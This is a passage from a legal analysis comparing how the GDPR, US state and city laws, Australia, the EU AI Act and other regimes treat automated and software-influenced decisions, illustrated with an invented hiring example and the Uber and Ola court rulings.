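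BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, describes how Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud and told them that the decision was final. Uber's software looked for fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of an operational risk team then examined the case, and internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's findings. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling in the dispute, both employees had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver. The district court accepted this as human intervention.

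On paper, the procedure exceeded the guidelines' requirements, since two people had the power to decide and were instructed to look beyond the output. Even so, the Court of Appeal found that three of the four deactivations were solely automated. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures showing that the Kraków team had spoken to a driver after a first warning and temporary block and then based its decision on that conversation. Uber had failed to show that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

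The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, and the court found that this made it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened.

An interview is an imperfect test of human involvement. An employee can study trip records for an hour without calling the driver, or call the driver after already reaching a decision. The GDPR also treats a chance to express one's view as a separate safeguard that applies when a solely automated decision is allowed, so using an interview as evidence that the decision was not solely automated is a little odd. But an interview leaves some evidence of human involvement, and Uber had offered little else. The ruling is probably best understood as requiring a company that relies on human review to prove what its reviewers did in the particular case, rather than just describe its procedure.

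The court decided two related cases on the same day, and reviewers mattered less in them. One concerned Uber's matching, pricing and ratings. The other concerned a similar company, Ola, and its fraud scores, trip allocation and the "earning profiles" it kept on drivers. According to WageIndicator's summary, the parties in the Ola case mainly disputed whether the decisions affected drivers seriously enough and whether Ola could rely on an exception to withhold information. The district court had found in 2021 that Ola used an entirely automated system to deduct money from one driver's earnings. According to LatestLaws, the drivers' lawyer said he knew of no earlier case in which a court had found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22.

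Both companies had to give the drivers enough information to understand the decisions or challenge them. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### The recruitment example

The automatic rejection of the 600 applicants meets all three elements of Article 22(1). It is a decision, nobody reads the applications, and the loss of a job opportunity is serious enough to be among the examples in the GDPR's preamble. This is true even though the manager chose the cut-off, and it would still be true if the employer offered a second look to anyone who complained.

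Some of the other 400 applicants may have received a human decision and others a solely automated one. The recruiter departed from the ranking for 20 of them, which shows that she has the authority to disagree with it and sometimes does. That is better evidence of human involvement than Uber offered in Amsterdam, but it does not show that she considered the other 380. Suppose she read the top 50 files carefully and then scrolled through the rest, stopping where something looked odd. The ICO expects real involvement in every decision about a person, so the applicant ranked 30th would have received a human decision. The applicant ranked 390th would have received a solely automated one if the recruiter scrolled past the file.

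Her working hours would help to settle the matter. At thirty seconds a file, 400 files take three hours and twenty minutes. At ten minutes a file, they take almost 67 hours, or more than eight working days. If records show that she finished in a morning, the employer will have trouble proving that she weighed every application. If she saw only names, scores and ranks, she could not have been meaningfully involved however long she took, because she had no information on which to base a disagreement.

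### Adding a reviewer to escape the rule

A rule that covers only decisions taken by software alone gives organisations a reason to add a person who changes nothing. The employer could ask the recruiter to confirm the 600 rejections as well. This would take her fifty minutes at five seconds each, whereas reading each application for three minutes would take thirty hours. If either were enough to make Article 22 inapplicable, few employers would pay for the thirty hours.

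Token review does not count as human involvement, a reading that the EU guidelines, Article 22A and the Amsterdam ruling all support. If a recruiter spent fifty minutes clicking through the 600 rejections, they would still be solely automated. But someone has to prove that the review was a token one, and a rejected applicant sees only the email. She does not know whether a recruiter opened her file, or for how long. The drivers in Amsterdam had a trade union's backing and still lost on this point in the first court. The Court of Appeal required Uber to substantiate its reviews, which makes such claims more realistic, provided other courts follow the ruling.

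The reply also does not address reviewers who do their job properly but depend heavily on the software. Metikoš objects that in many situations a person takes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial supporting role. The person affected then has just as much reason to want an explanation of the algorithm. The Amsterdam court relied on the English and French versions of the GDPR to limit the right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. Metikoš thinks those versions also allow a broader reading. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for this information even though the decision was not fully automated.

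The narrow rule encourages organisations to put a competent person in the process, and it spares them from treating every decision in which someone consulted a spreadsheet as automated. But it makes a person's protection depend on a distinction that is hard to observe from outside. If the recruiter spends three minutes properly considering one file and five seconds on another, only the second applicant is protected by Article 22, even if the ranking decided both cases.

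Regulators can find out more easily than applicants whether software alone made a decision, because they can demand logs of how long a recruiter spent on each file and how often she departed from the ranking. The EDPB plans an enforcement action on recruitment in 2027.

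## Software that influences a human decision

The recruiter in the invented company may read all 400 ranked applications carefully and still let the ranking sway her. Article 22 of the GDPR would not cover those decisions, but an influence test can, because it applies to software that affects a human decision strongly enough.

Lawmakers and regulators in the United States and Australia have written several tests for software that influences a human decision. Three of them contain the word "substantially", but the definitions behind it differ so much that the word is a poor guide to how strict the tests are. California's test requires the software to have the most influence, and those of Colorado and Australia require the least. The EU's AI Act instead begins with a list of uses.

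### California: replacing a person

California's privacy agency, the CPPA, initially proposed to regulate technology used "to execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". Technology substantially facilitated a decision if its output was used as a key factor, so the rules would have applied to an employer whose recruiter relied heavily on a software ranking. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to be careful not to stifle the AI industry. The agency later narrowed the definition.

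The final version, which Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes, applies to technology that processes personal information "to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it "uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement". The word "substantially" therefore adds very little, and whether the rule covers a technology depends almost entirely on what counts as human involvement.

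Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out the three conditions. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. These conditions resemble the British regulator's criteria for meaningful involvement. California's rule really belongs with the rules on solely automated decisions. If the recruiter reads an applicant's file properly, the applicant has no rights under California's rule, even if the ranking changed the outcome.

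Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 when they use such technology to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. They must give notice beforehand and offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception to the second duty for hiring software that a business uses solely to assess ability to do the job, if the software works and does not unlawfully discriminate. The invented employer would probably try to rely on that exception for its 600 automatic rejections.

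The rules leave out many small firms. They apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

### New York City: weighing the score

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers some decisions that a person makes. It applies to tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, if an employer uses the result to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about hiring or promotion. The employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. According to the IT company's guide *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in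 2026*, the law does not cover software that stores CVs or contacts candidates without scoring them.

Under the city's rules, an employer can meet the test in three ways:

- it relies on the output alone and considers nothing else;
- it uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
- it uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgment.

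Suppose an employer judges candidates on the software's score, their experience, a writing test and references, with a weight of 25% each. The law does not apply, because the score counts for no more than anything else. If the employer raises the score's weight to 28% and lowers each of the others to 24%, the law applies.

Few recruiters assign a percentage weight to each factor in a decision, so the employer has to describe how its staff weigh them, and it can choose the description that suits it. The employer also has a motive to conclude that the law does not apply, since a published audit showing that the software disadvantages women or Black applicants could help someone sue for discrimination. An employer that reaches this conclusion need not report it to anyone.

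In 2024 a team led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The team could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer without an audit on its website may have no such tool, may consider its tool too unimportant to count, or may be ignoring its duties. The team called this situation "null compliance".

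The city's own checks have not cleared this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law, which called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one. One company may account for several of these instances, and they are only potential breaches, so the figures do not give a rate of non-compliance. But the gap suggests that the department missed many potential breaches.

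The department had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. An employer that believes its tool falls outside the law behaves the same way. The department committed to most of the auditors' recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Stricter inspections would help, but an inspector would still need evidence of what the recruiter was thinking in order to show that a score outweighed everything else.

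### US federal agencies: a principal basis

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to manage the risks of their own "high-impact" AI systems more closely. A system is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis for decisions or actions" that have a "legal, material, binding, or significant" effect on, for example, a person, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a law firm's summary.

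This test is a little wider than New York City's because "a principal basis" need not be the only one. A score that counts only as much as an interview can qualify, although it does not outweigh every other criterion. A score that an official treats as one minor item among ten clearly does not qualify. Canada's rule for its federal departments is wider still, since it covers systems that assist or replace an official's judgment.

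Under the Biden administration, agencies used separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the 2025 memorandum merged the two. The memorandum also excluded common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation.

Agencies still use the definition when they report their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify many uses of off-the-shelf commercial AI through a form, because reporting each one individually would not have been feasible, but it required individual reports on every high-impact use. The definition therefore helps determine how the government reports its own uses of AI, and it gives no protection to people applying to private companies.

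### Colorado: from "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

The Colorado AI Act of May 2024 applied to AI that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. The definition was broader than the word "substantial" suggests. An AI output qualified if it assisted in making the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome", even if it did not alter it.

The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, and after a challenge in federal court the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions from that date. Davis Wright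 Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) cautioned that the AI company xAI's pending lawsuit might still delay the new law.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the 2024 act's requirements for risk management and impact assessments. An organisation must give notice that it uses the software and, if the decision goes against someone, describe the software's role within 30 days. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to have a human reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

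All this depends on whether the software "materially influences" the decision. Its output must be "a non-de minimis factor", which in ordinary legal usage means more than trifling, and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

In August 2026 the attorney general's office published two explanations of "de minimis" and asked the public to choose between them. Under the first, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". It does not become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* notes that a recommendation that only nudges a decision would probably be covered under this explanation. Under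 the second, a factor is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", which may be the case when independent factors "played a significantly larger role".

The office chose the second version for its draft of 6 October, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce. This is strange because legislators removed "substantial factor" from the statute, and the regulator then proposed to use it to explain the words that had replaced it. The phrase would also be narrower than in 2024, when it was enough that the output could have altered the outcome. Consumer groups could fairly argue that the statute covers any influence that is more than trifling, even if it is less than substantial.

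Under the second version, the attorney general's office would consider whether the person deciding looked at other information, understood the subject and had the authority to decide differently. These are roughly California's three conditions. Zweifel-Keegan calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different", which is right going by the statute, but the main difference left in the draft is that Colorado also compares how much the output and the other information counted. If a competent recruiter read the whole file but gave the ranking the most weight, Colorado's rules would cover her employer and California's would not.

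#### Who has to prove the influence

Under both August versions, software output was presumed to have influenced a decision if the software ranked or scored a person, the decision-maker saw that rank or score or received data the software had already screened, and the outcome was consistent with the output. The employer could rebut this presumption with evidence.

Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. It applies to a trained reviewer who reaches the software's conclusion independently as well as to one who merely copies it, and such independent agreement will be more common the more accurate the software is. He adds that companies will have less reason to pay for human review if agreement with the software counts against them.

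The recruitment example supports the first part of this. Suppose the recruiter would have agreed with the ranking on 320 of the 400 applicants without seeing it, but agrees on 380 after seeing it. The ranking then changed at least 60 outcomes. The presumption covers all 380 and may be wrong for as many as 320 of them. But the employer's records show only the 380 agreements, so neither the applicants nor the attorney general can tell which outcomes the ranking changed. Removing the consistency condition, as Crenshaw proposes, would not make those outcomes easier to identify.

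Under the first August version, the employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter recorded her own judgment before she had access to the software's output. That record would show where the ranking changed her mind. The second version did not list this kind of evidence, although Crenshaw says the October draft accepts "other contemporaneous evidence". Leaving it out of the final rules would be unfortunate, because it is the most direct evidence of influence that an ordinary employer could collect.

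In Colorado, the presumption would also require the company, which has the records, to explain itself, whereas in Nuremberg and Vienna people who wanted to challenge a credit score had to show that it had decided something about them. Crenshaw expected the final rules only shortly before the law takes effect.

### Australia: substantially and directly related

Australia's rule starts on 10 December 2026, three weeks before the two American ones. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, it applies when an organisation uses personal information in a computer program that makes a decision or does something "substantially and directly related to making a decision". It covers a decision only if one could reasonably foresee a significant effect on someone's rights or interests. The government's explanatory memorandum treats a program's contribution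 as substantial when it is a key factor in the human decision, which is almost the test that California considered and abandoned.

Australia's test, "substantially and directly", seems to require more influence than Colorado's "non-de minimis", at least if one ignores the draft rules. But Colorado's law covers only areas such as work, housing and credit, and it excludes a long list of technologies. The Australian rule has neither limit, so an organisation has to consider every program it uses and every kind of serious decision.

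The duty is light. According to Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*, the organisation must state in its privacy policy the kinds of personal information its programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they contribute to substantially and directly. A rejected applicant could learn from the policy that the employer ranks candidates by computer, but not what her rank was or whether it affected the decision.

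In May 2026 the OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, used its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) to ask for views on how to apply the test. The response from DECA (2026) reproduces the regulator's factors, which include how heavily people rely on the output, how likely they are to override it, and whether it is advice or determines the decision. The factors are sensible, but they describe how staff use a program, which may vary from one employee to the next, and a company has to summarise that use in one policy. Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) lists both this threshold and the meaning of "decision" as open questions.

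The Governance Institute of Australia's *OAIC Automated Decision Making privacy reforms* (2026) proposes narrowing the term "computer program" to programs that "think, act or learn autonomously", which it defines as cases where automated decisions are made without human oversight. This would exclude spreadsheets, but also the if-then software that calculates benefits. It would come close to turning a test of whether software influences a decision back into a rule on decisions made by software alone.

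### The AI Act: a list, an exemption and profiling

The EU's AI Act classifies a system before anyone has used it on a particular person. Annex III lists uses that normally make a system high-risk, including credit scoring, decisions on public benefits, and recruitment. The recruitment entry covers systems intended to analyse and filter applications or to evaluate candidates.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it does not significantly endanger anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes having no material influence on what people decide. The system must also do one of four limited things:

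- perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to one format;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a letter;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing or translating files.

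The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. Software that ranks job applicants by their expected performance profiles them, so it remains high-risk however often the recruiter departs from the ranking. The software's influence on the decision, which the Colorado rules address at length, does not affect this classification.

The classification does not depend on how recruiters use the system, because the provider has to classify it before selling it, when it cannot know whether recruiters will study its rankings or simply accept them. A test based on the recruiter's conduct would give the same product different classifications in different offices. The drawback is that a system whose score is only a minor consideration must meet the same requirements as one whose score decides the outcome. Most disputes will probably be about whether a tool profiles people at all.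 A program that extracts job titles from a CV arguably does not, while one that uses those titles to estimate how long the applicant will stay clearly does.

An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has delayed the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the obligations for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the date given on the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For systems that are high-risk because they belong to products such as machinery, the deadline is 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also published draft guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. An individual's right to an explanation under Article 86 depends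 on this classification.

### The recruitment example under each test

In the table, the invented employer is large enough for each law to apply, and the federal test applies because a US agency is doing the hiring. The last column adds a different tool, a language model that shortens each CV to three lines without scoring applicants.

| Test | The 600 automatic rejections | The 400 ranked applicants | A tool that only summarises CVs |
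|---|---|---|---|
| California: "replace or substantially replace" | Covered, though the hiring exception may remove the opt-out and appeal | Covered only where the recruiter did not properly review the file | Not covered if she also reads the CVs; doubtful if she reads only the summaries |
| New York City: "substantially assist or replace" | Covered | Covered if the rank outweighs every other criterion or overrules her | Probably not covered, as there is no score or ranking |
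| US agencies: "a principal basis" | Covered | Probably covered, given 95% agreement | Doubtful |
| Colorado 2024: "substantial factor" (never in force) | Would have been covered | Would have been covered | Probably would have been covered |
| Colorado 2026: "materially influence" | Covered | Presumably covered for the 380 where she followed the ranking, unless the employer proves otherwise | Not covered if it only summarises |
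| Australia: "substantially and directly related" | Covered | Probably covered | Covered if the summary is a key factor |
| EU AI Act: Annex III and Article 6(3) | High-risk | High-risk | Possibly exempt as preparation, unless it profiles |

The tests differ most on the summaries, less on the 400, and hardly at all on the 600, whom a rule on solely automated decisions would also protect.

### Evasion, spreadsheets and search

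Organisations can change their practices to fall outside a narrow test. Under California's definition, an employer can take its software outside the rules by having a trained person review each case. If the reviewer does this properly, the public gains something from the rule, even though applicants get no notice. Under New York City's test, an employer can avoid the rules without benefiting anyone, by lowering the score's official weight by a few points while its recruiters work as before.

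A broad test can cover tools that nobody thinks of as making decisions. The Colorado General Assembly defined the technology by whether people use its output to "make, guide, or assist a decision" about someone. That phrase alone would cover a calculator, so the legislators excluded calculators by name, along with databases, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning.

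Exclusions of this kind can treat similar tools differently. Suppose a manager enters applicants' test results and years of experience in a spreadsheet, applies a formula she found online, and sorts the rows. She then invites the top 20, glancing at the files as she goes. The spreadsheet has ranked people just as recruitment software would, but the employer has a good argument that Colorado's law does not apply.

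In California, by contrast, the regulations apply to any technology that meets their definition. The CPPA gave this answer when someone objected that, because it had removed references to artificial intelligence from the regulations, companies might call their software AI to escape them. National Law Review notes that even a spreadsheet can qualify if it replaces human decision-making. An earlier draft of the regulations gave the example of using a spreadsheet to decide whom to promote, but the agency later dropped it. So if the manager rejects everyone below row 20 without looking at the files, her use of the spreadsheet meets California's narrower test but perhaps not Colorado's wider one.

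Search is similar. When a recruiter types "Python, Denver" into a database of 1,000 CVs and reads only the first 20 results, the software determines whom she considers. Colorado's statute excludes "search" from consequential decisions, along with advertising and content moderation. The legislators were probably thinking of web search engines, but the word is not limited to them. Rules that covered every search would be absurd, since almost all office work involves searching. A rule could reasonably distinguish a search that returns everyone who meets a stated condition from one that ranks candidates by predicted suitability, because only the second involves an assessment that the recruiter might have made differently.

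CV summaries will probably cause more trouble than either, because they are convenient and don't produce a number. If a summary omits that an applicant spent a five-year gap caring for a parent, the recruiter may reject her for the gap without knowing the reason for it. Colorado excludes tools that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. But the draft rules treat an opinion or characterisation as an inference, so a summary that describes an applicant as "lacking leadership experience" contains one. Whether a tool only summarises will therefore depend on what it writes, which may change from one CV to the next.

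The harm done by an overly broad test depends on what the law then requires of an organisation. In Australia, it adds an unnecessary line to a privacy policy, although applicants will learn little from these policies if every employer includes the same line. In Colorado, an employer that receives 1,000 applications and hires five people may have to send 995 explanations. It could produce most of them from a template, but it could not handle human reconsideration that way. An annual audit or the AI Act's requirements cost much more, so they are harder to justify for a tool that barely affects the decision. A low threshold for notice and a higher one for expensive duties would therefore be reasonable, but none of these laws combines the two.

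New York City's experience suggests that evasion is a bigger worry than spreadsheets, at least where the organisation classifies itself and keeps all the evidence. This is limited evidence, because it comes from one city's law, which was weakly enforced as well as weakly defined. Colorado's presumption deals with the problem more directly, because an employer that claims its ranking hardly mattered would have to support the claim. From January 2028, the state's attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the office has filed and how often it gave companies time to correct a violation. Those reports will not include companies that decided the law did not apply to them and were never asked to explain that decision.

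## Bans, permissions and the rights of the person affected

The invented employer's software rejected 600 applicants, and under almost every test those rejections count as automated decisions. Legal systems differ on what follows. EU law forbids the employer to decide this way unless an exception applies, while Britain mostly allows it and gives the rejected applicants ways to respond. South Korea lets people refuse some automated decisions, and Brazil gives them a right to a review, which software may carry out. An EU directive on platform work goes furthest, requiring humans to make the most serious decisions about drivers and couriers.

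### The exceptions to Article 22

Article 22(2) of the GDPR permits a significant decision by software alone in three cases:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A decision that uses sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, also requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards.

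The employer would probably rely on the contract exception. The EU data protection authorities interpret it narrowly in their 2018 guidelines, so automation is not "necessary" if an effective and less intrusive method exists. In their example, a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically find suitable candidates unless software first removes the irrelevant ones. The exception is therefore easier to claim when more applicants are affected. The invented employer received only 1,000 applications. At three minutes each, a recruiter could read them all in 50 hours, which is tedious but feasible, so it is doubtful that the exception applies.

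Consent would not help much, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given, and an applicant who expects refusal to end her chance of the job can't easily refuse.

### Whether Article 22 is a ban

Lawyers long disagreed about whether the "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions forbids them or only lets a person object to them. If it is a ban and no exception applies, an employer that lets an algorithm alone decide on 600 applicants breaks the law in all 600 cases, even if nobody complains. If it is a right to object, the employer may go ahead and has to deal only with the applicants who object.

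The text gives some support to the second reading. The article is worded as a right and appears in the chapter on individual rights, in a section whose heading begins "Right to object". Elsewhere, the EU's legislators worded bans explicitly. Under Article 9 of the GDPR, processing sensitive data "shall be prohibited", and a directive on police data, adopted on the same day as the GDPR, requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that no law authorises.

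The best argument for reading the GDPR's rule as a ban comes from its exceptions, one of which is explicit consent. Requiring consent would be strange if an organisation could make automated decisions anyway until somebody objected. The GDPR's preamble also lists the situations in which automated decisions "should be allowed", which implies that they are otherwise not allowed. In practice, a right to object may also fail the applicants who most need protection, because they may not know that software rejected them.

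The guidelines treat Article 22 as a general prohibition. In the SCHUFA ruling the CJEU agreed, calling the article a "prohibition in principle" that applies without anyone having to invoke it. The court discussed this only briefly, but the ruling settled the matter for courts in the EU unless the article's wording changes.

### Permission with safeguards in Britain

Britain gave up the general ban in February 2026. Article 22B of the UK GDPR keeps a prohibition for two kinds of solely automated decision. One kind uses sensitive data, and the exceptions are again explicit consent or a substantial public interest, the latter only if the decision is also necessary for a contract or if law requires or authorises it. The other kind relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for purposes such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people. Any other significant decision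 may be fully automated if the organisation has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must:

- give the person information about the decision;
- let her make representations about it;
- let her obtain human intervention;
- let her contest it.

A British employer could therefore reject the 600 automatically. If 5% of them asked for human review, a recruiter would read 30 files. At three minutes each, that would take an hour and a half, compared with thirty hours for all 600. Reviewing only on request is the main economic attraction of the British model, and also its weakness, because it helps only people who understand what happened and have the energy to complain. An applicant who sends out eighty applications a month will probably not contest each rejection.

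It could also be hard to tell when a decision uses sensitive data. If an applicant explains a gap in her CV by mentioning cancer treatment, and the software scores the whole text, a rejection may rest partly on health data, and the ban would then apply again. The employer may be unable to tell whether the mention of treatment affected the score.

With Parliament's approval, the government can make regulations under Article 22D that specify what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement and which effects are significant. The regulations can also add safeguards. Ministers could use this power to settle some hard cases faster than courts would, but they could also decide that a fairly superficial review is enough.

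### Refusal in South Korea and review in Brazil

Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, in force since March 2024, covers decisions by fully automated systems, including AI. A person can refuse such a decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties. The organisation must then either not apply the decision or have a human reconsider the case, unless it has a good reason not to. China's Article 24 also gives people a right to refuse, and California lets people opt out of some automated decisions before an organisation makes them.

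The Korean right to refuse an automated decision does not apply if the organisation relies on the person's consent, on a legal provision or on a contract, including steps the person requested before signing one. These exceptions are almost the same as the three in the GDPR. An employer would argue that applicants request screening by applying, and that argument might well succeed. The applicant could still ask for an explanation, because the exceptions limit only the right to refuse. Organisations must also publish the criteria and procedures they use for automated decisions.

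Brazil neither bans solely automated decisions nor gives people a right to refuse them. Article 20 of its data protection law lets people request a review of such decisions when they affect their interests, including decisions that define their professional, consumer or credit profile. "Affect their interests" is a lower threshold than the GDPR's "significantly affects". But the reviewer does not have to be human. The original law of 2018 required review by a natural person, and the government removed those words before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore a version of the requirement in 2019, but the president vetoed it, partly out of concern for start-ups and the cost of credit.

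A review by software can still be useful if the first decision rested on wrong data, such as two years of experience instead of twelve. It will not help an applicant whose data were correct but whose unusual career the model scored badly, because the same model will presumably score it badly again. She can ask for the criteria and procedures used, but the company may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

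### Decisions reserved for people

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers both employees and self-employed people who work through digital labour platforms. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does the worker equivalent harm. Neither consent nor a contract lifts this requirement. The suspensions for which the Dutch regulator fined Uber would have broken such a rule even if Uber had proved them necessary.

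Platforms may still use software to flag suspicious accounts or recommend suspensions, so the directive has to deal with staff who merely approve what the software recommends. It requires platforms to employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. It also protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so, because employees can't freely use that authority if their managers count overrides against them. None of the general rules on automated decisions discussed here gives reviewers this protection.

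Under Article 11, workers can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system took *or supported*. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension by the time it takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

The rule can slow the response in urgent cases. If a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, an automatic suspension would take a second, but under the directive somebody has to be on duty to make the decision. A large platform can afford the staff, and platforms would be tempted to use an emergency exception for ordinary fraud alerts. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

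| Rule | Can software decide alone? | What the person can demand | The 600 rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only under one of three exceptions | Human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest, under the contract and consent exceptions | Probably unlawful |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22B to 22D | Usually | Information, human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest | Lawful with the safeguards, unless sensitive data played a part |
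| South Korea, Article 37-2 | Usually, until the person validly refuses | Refusal in some cases; an explanation | Refusal doubtful, explanation available |
| Brazil, Article 20 | Yes | A review, possibly by software; the criteria used | Lawful, with a review on request |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Not for suspension, termination or similar harm | Written reasons and a review | Outside the rule, unless the employer is a platform |

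### The right to an explanation

An applicant can hardly contest a rejection without knowing the reason for it. Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention explanations, but the preamble does, and lawyers argued for years over whether the regulation contained a right to one. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled in case C-203/22 that Article 15(1)(h) provides this right. That article lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The case concerned an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had refused a contract costing €10 a month.

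The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty, because she could not understand either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

In the recruitment example, the employer's letter might tell an applicant that she scored 58, that the cut-off was 60, and that a third year of experience would have raised her score to 61. She can check this against her CV and correct any mistake. But the employer can choose which variation to report. The letter may be accurate and still omit that the software also took off five points for a career break, which a lawyer would most want to know. The court's main requirement, an explanation of the principles actually applied, should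 prevent such omissions if authorities take it seriously.

Austrian law generally excluded access to information that would endanger a business secret. The CJEU also held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the person may see.

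Article 86 of the AI Act gives people another right to an explanation, which also covers decisions made by humans. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III (except systems for critical infrastructure), and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

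The 400 ranked applicants would gain most from this. If the recruiter properly considers a file, Article 22 does not cover her decision, and it is uncertain whether the right under Article 15(1)(h) applies. Under Article 86, the employer would still have to explain what part the ranking played. The employer may not know exactly how the vendor's software produced the ranking, but it can disclose the applicant's rank, how the recruiter used it and what else she considered.

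Article 86 applies only if no other EU law provides the right, so for the 600 the GDPR comes first. Since the EU has postponed the rules for Annex III systems, it is doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

### The Commission's proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the GDPR's "right not to be subject" to solely automated significant decisions with a conditional permission. Under the proposal, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only if it meets one of the three existing conditions. The Commission also proposed specifying in the contract condition that automation can be necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The proposal is part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which has moved more slowly than the omnibus on the AI Act.

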